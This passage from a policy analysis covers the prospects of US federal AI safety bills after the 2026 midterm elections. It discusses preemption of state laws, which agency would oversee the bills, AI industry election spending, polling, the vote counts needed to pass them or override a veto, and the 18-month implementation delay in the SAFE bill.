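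The newest bills all leave stronger state laws alone, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Maloy, the Republican, gave this as a reason for supporting SAFE, saying it "leaves room for Utah". But dropping preemption may lose other votes, because preemption was the part of the original bargain that most appealed to industry and many Republicans. The Republican who wrote the first version of Trahan's bill with her has not joined the revised one, though the two were still talking in December.

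Members also disagree about which department should be in charge. SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER would put the Commerce Department in charge, while the kill switch bill gives its powers to Homeland Security and Hawley's bill relies on the Energy Department. The choice of department can bring in a different committee, whose chair may want changes. Beyer said that SAFE's sponsors were working with the "committees of jurisdiction", which suggests they expect more than one committee to claim jurisdiction over the bill.

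The choice of agency also affects secrecy. Trahan wants the Commerce Department to have responsibility, "out in the open", and not "buried inside the national security apparatus". Her bill would therefore have a civilian office regulate threats to national security.

### Money on both sides

AI companies and their investors can also spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that may spend unlimited sums to influence elections), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group favors a single national policy and opposes separate state rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor stronger AI safeguards.

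Money like this can influence a bill without changing anyone's mind. A member who fears a well-funded opponent in the next primary may avoid sponsoring a bill or delay it. But the industry is divided, so a member who supports regulation can now hope for help from part of it. In early December, Brockman himself joined Altman in calling for standards to keep people in control of AI as it approaches superintelligence. That general call does not commit OpenAI to SAFE, and the company's own blueprint would not let CAISI block a model.

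The companies will probably spend more on the 2028 election. Transformer's series on that election predicts that AI money will far exceed what the industry spent in the midterms.

### What the election changed

Democrats won at least 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 in November, and at least 55 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The law firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda in January. Senator Maria Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, and in October she published principles that would give the federal government a role in testing AI, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

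Public opinion points the same way. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. But "guardrails" can mean almost anything, so that 91% must include people who would disagree about every bill described here. The Reuters/Ipsos finding that 55% would welcome slower development is more relevant. Transformer's poll found that voters want the next president to support a slowdown.

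The election does not show that voters support pacing, though. WilmerHale found that candidates in both parties campaigned on jobs lost to AI, higher electricity bills that people blame on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. Congress could respond to all of these worries without regulating frontier research. A member with limited time may prefer a bill on children's use of chatbots, which voters understand immediately, to one on inputs to model development.

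Democrats also lack an agreed plan. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, described many members putting forward rival proposals in the weeks before the election. Sanders wants a ban, Schiff wants licensing, Trahan wants independent audits, and Klobuchar was negotiating with Thune. Some Democrats also worried at the time that Republicans would push through a weaker bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks before the new Congress takes over. The Thune-Klobuchar bill appeared far from a deal in October, and little of that session now remains.

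The bills have some Republican support to build on. Maloy thinks AI companies should have to "show they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use. Moran argues that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue". These are arguments for testing and emergency powers. None of the three has argued for a general limit on speed, although Maloy has put her name to a draft that would allow one.

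The new majority's committees can subpoena company records and question executives under oath without the president's approval. WilmerHale expects them to ask how companies test models before release and how they decide to use them. If a committee obtained the emails in which OpenAI's executives reportedly put speed ahead of monitoring, the emails could considerably strengthen the case for a law, or they could show that the decision had little to do with rivals.

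### The votes a law would need

Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Each bill needs a majority in the House and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. It becomes law if Trump signs it or does nothing for ten days (not counting Sundays) while Congress is in session. If he vetoes it, Congress can override him with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

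The table uses WilmerHale's seat counts and assumes that every member votes and every Democrat votes yes.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 5 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 34 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 12 |

WilmerHale's figures leave ten House seats and one Senate seat unassigned. If Democrats won all of them, they would need votes from 24 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto.

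Finding five Republican senators for a moderate bill looks possible, given Hawley's interest and Thune's willingness to negotiate. Overriding a veto would be much harder. About a fifth of House Republicans and more than a quarter of Republican senators would have to defy the president, and SAFE has one Republican sponsor so far. Congress overrode only one of Trump's ten first-term vetoes.

That one override was on the annual defense bill, which may offer another way to pass AI standards. Both parties usually want to pass the defense bill, and a president has to accept or reject all of it. Congress could add a security standard for model weights or a testing requirement, either of which would be easier to justify as a defense measure than a limit on the pace of AI development. But leaders of the armed services committees would have to agree, and they often remove controversial additions to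 protect the rest of the bill.

Trump could also change his mind. He signed the Accord two weeks after calling the alarm a hoax, and another incident like the Hugging Face attack, with real victims, might persuade him to accept a law. A law written days after a disaster would probably pass quickly, but members would have little time to fix its definitions.

### The 18-month wait

Most of SAFE would not apply until 18 months after it became law, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. If Trump signed it on July 1, 2027, most of its requirements would take effect on January 1, 2029, less than three weeks before his successor takes office. If a takeoff as fast as the one in Gan's racing scenario began on the day of the signing, it would be over before the limits on growth applied.

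There are ordinary reasons for the delay. CAISI would have to hire evaluators, write safety standards and give companies time to prepare. A rushed standard might also fail in court.

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. For a year and a half, the government could therefore halt one company's model but could not hold all companies to the same standards. A similar situation produced the June order against Anthropic, although SAFE would allow emergency orders only in cases of serious and immediate danger. Companies might also rush to train and deploy as much as possible before the standards took effect.

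Congress could shorten the wait by imposing the simpler duties first. Companies already know how many chips they have and which jobs run on them, so they could start reporting their computing use within a few months, and evaluators could start work at the companies while CAISI was still writing its safety standards. A temporary cap on research computing could follow as soon as the reports were reliable. Sponsors would have to write the cap into the bill itself, which would lose them some of the Republican votes they need.
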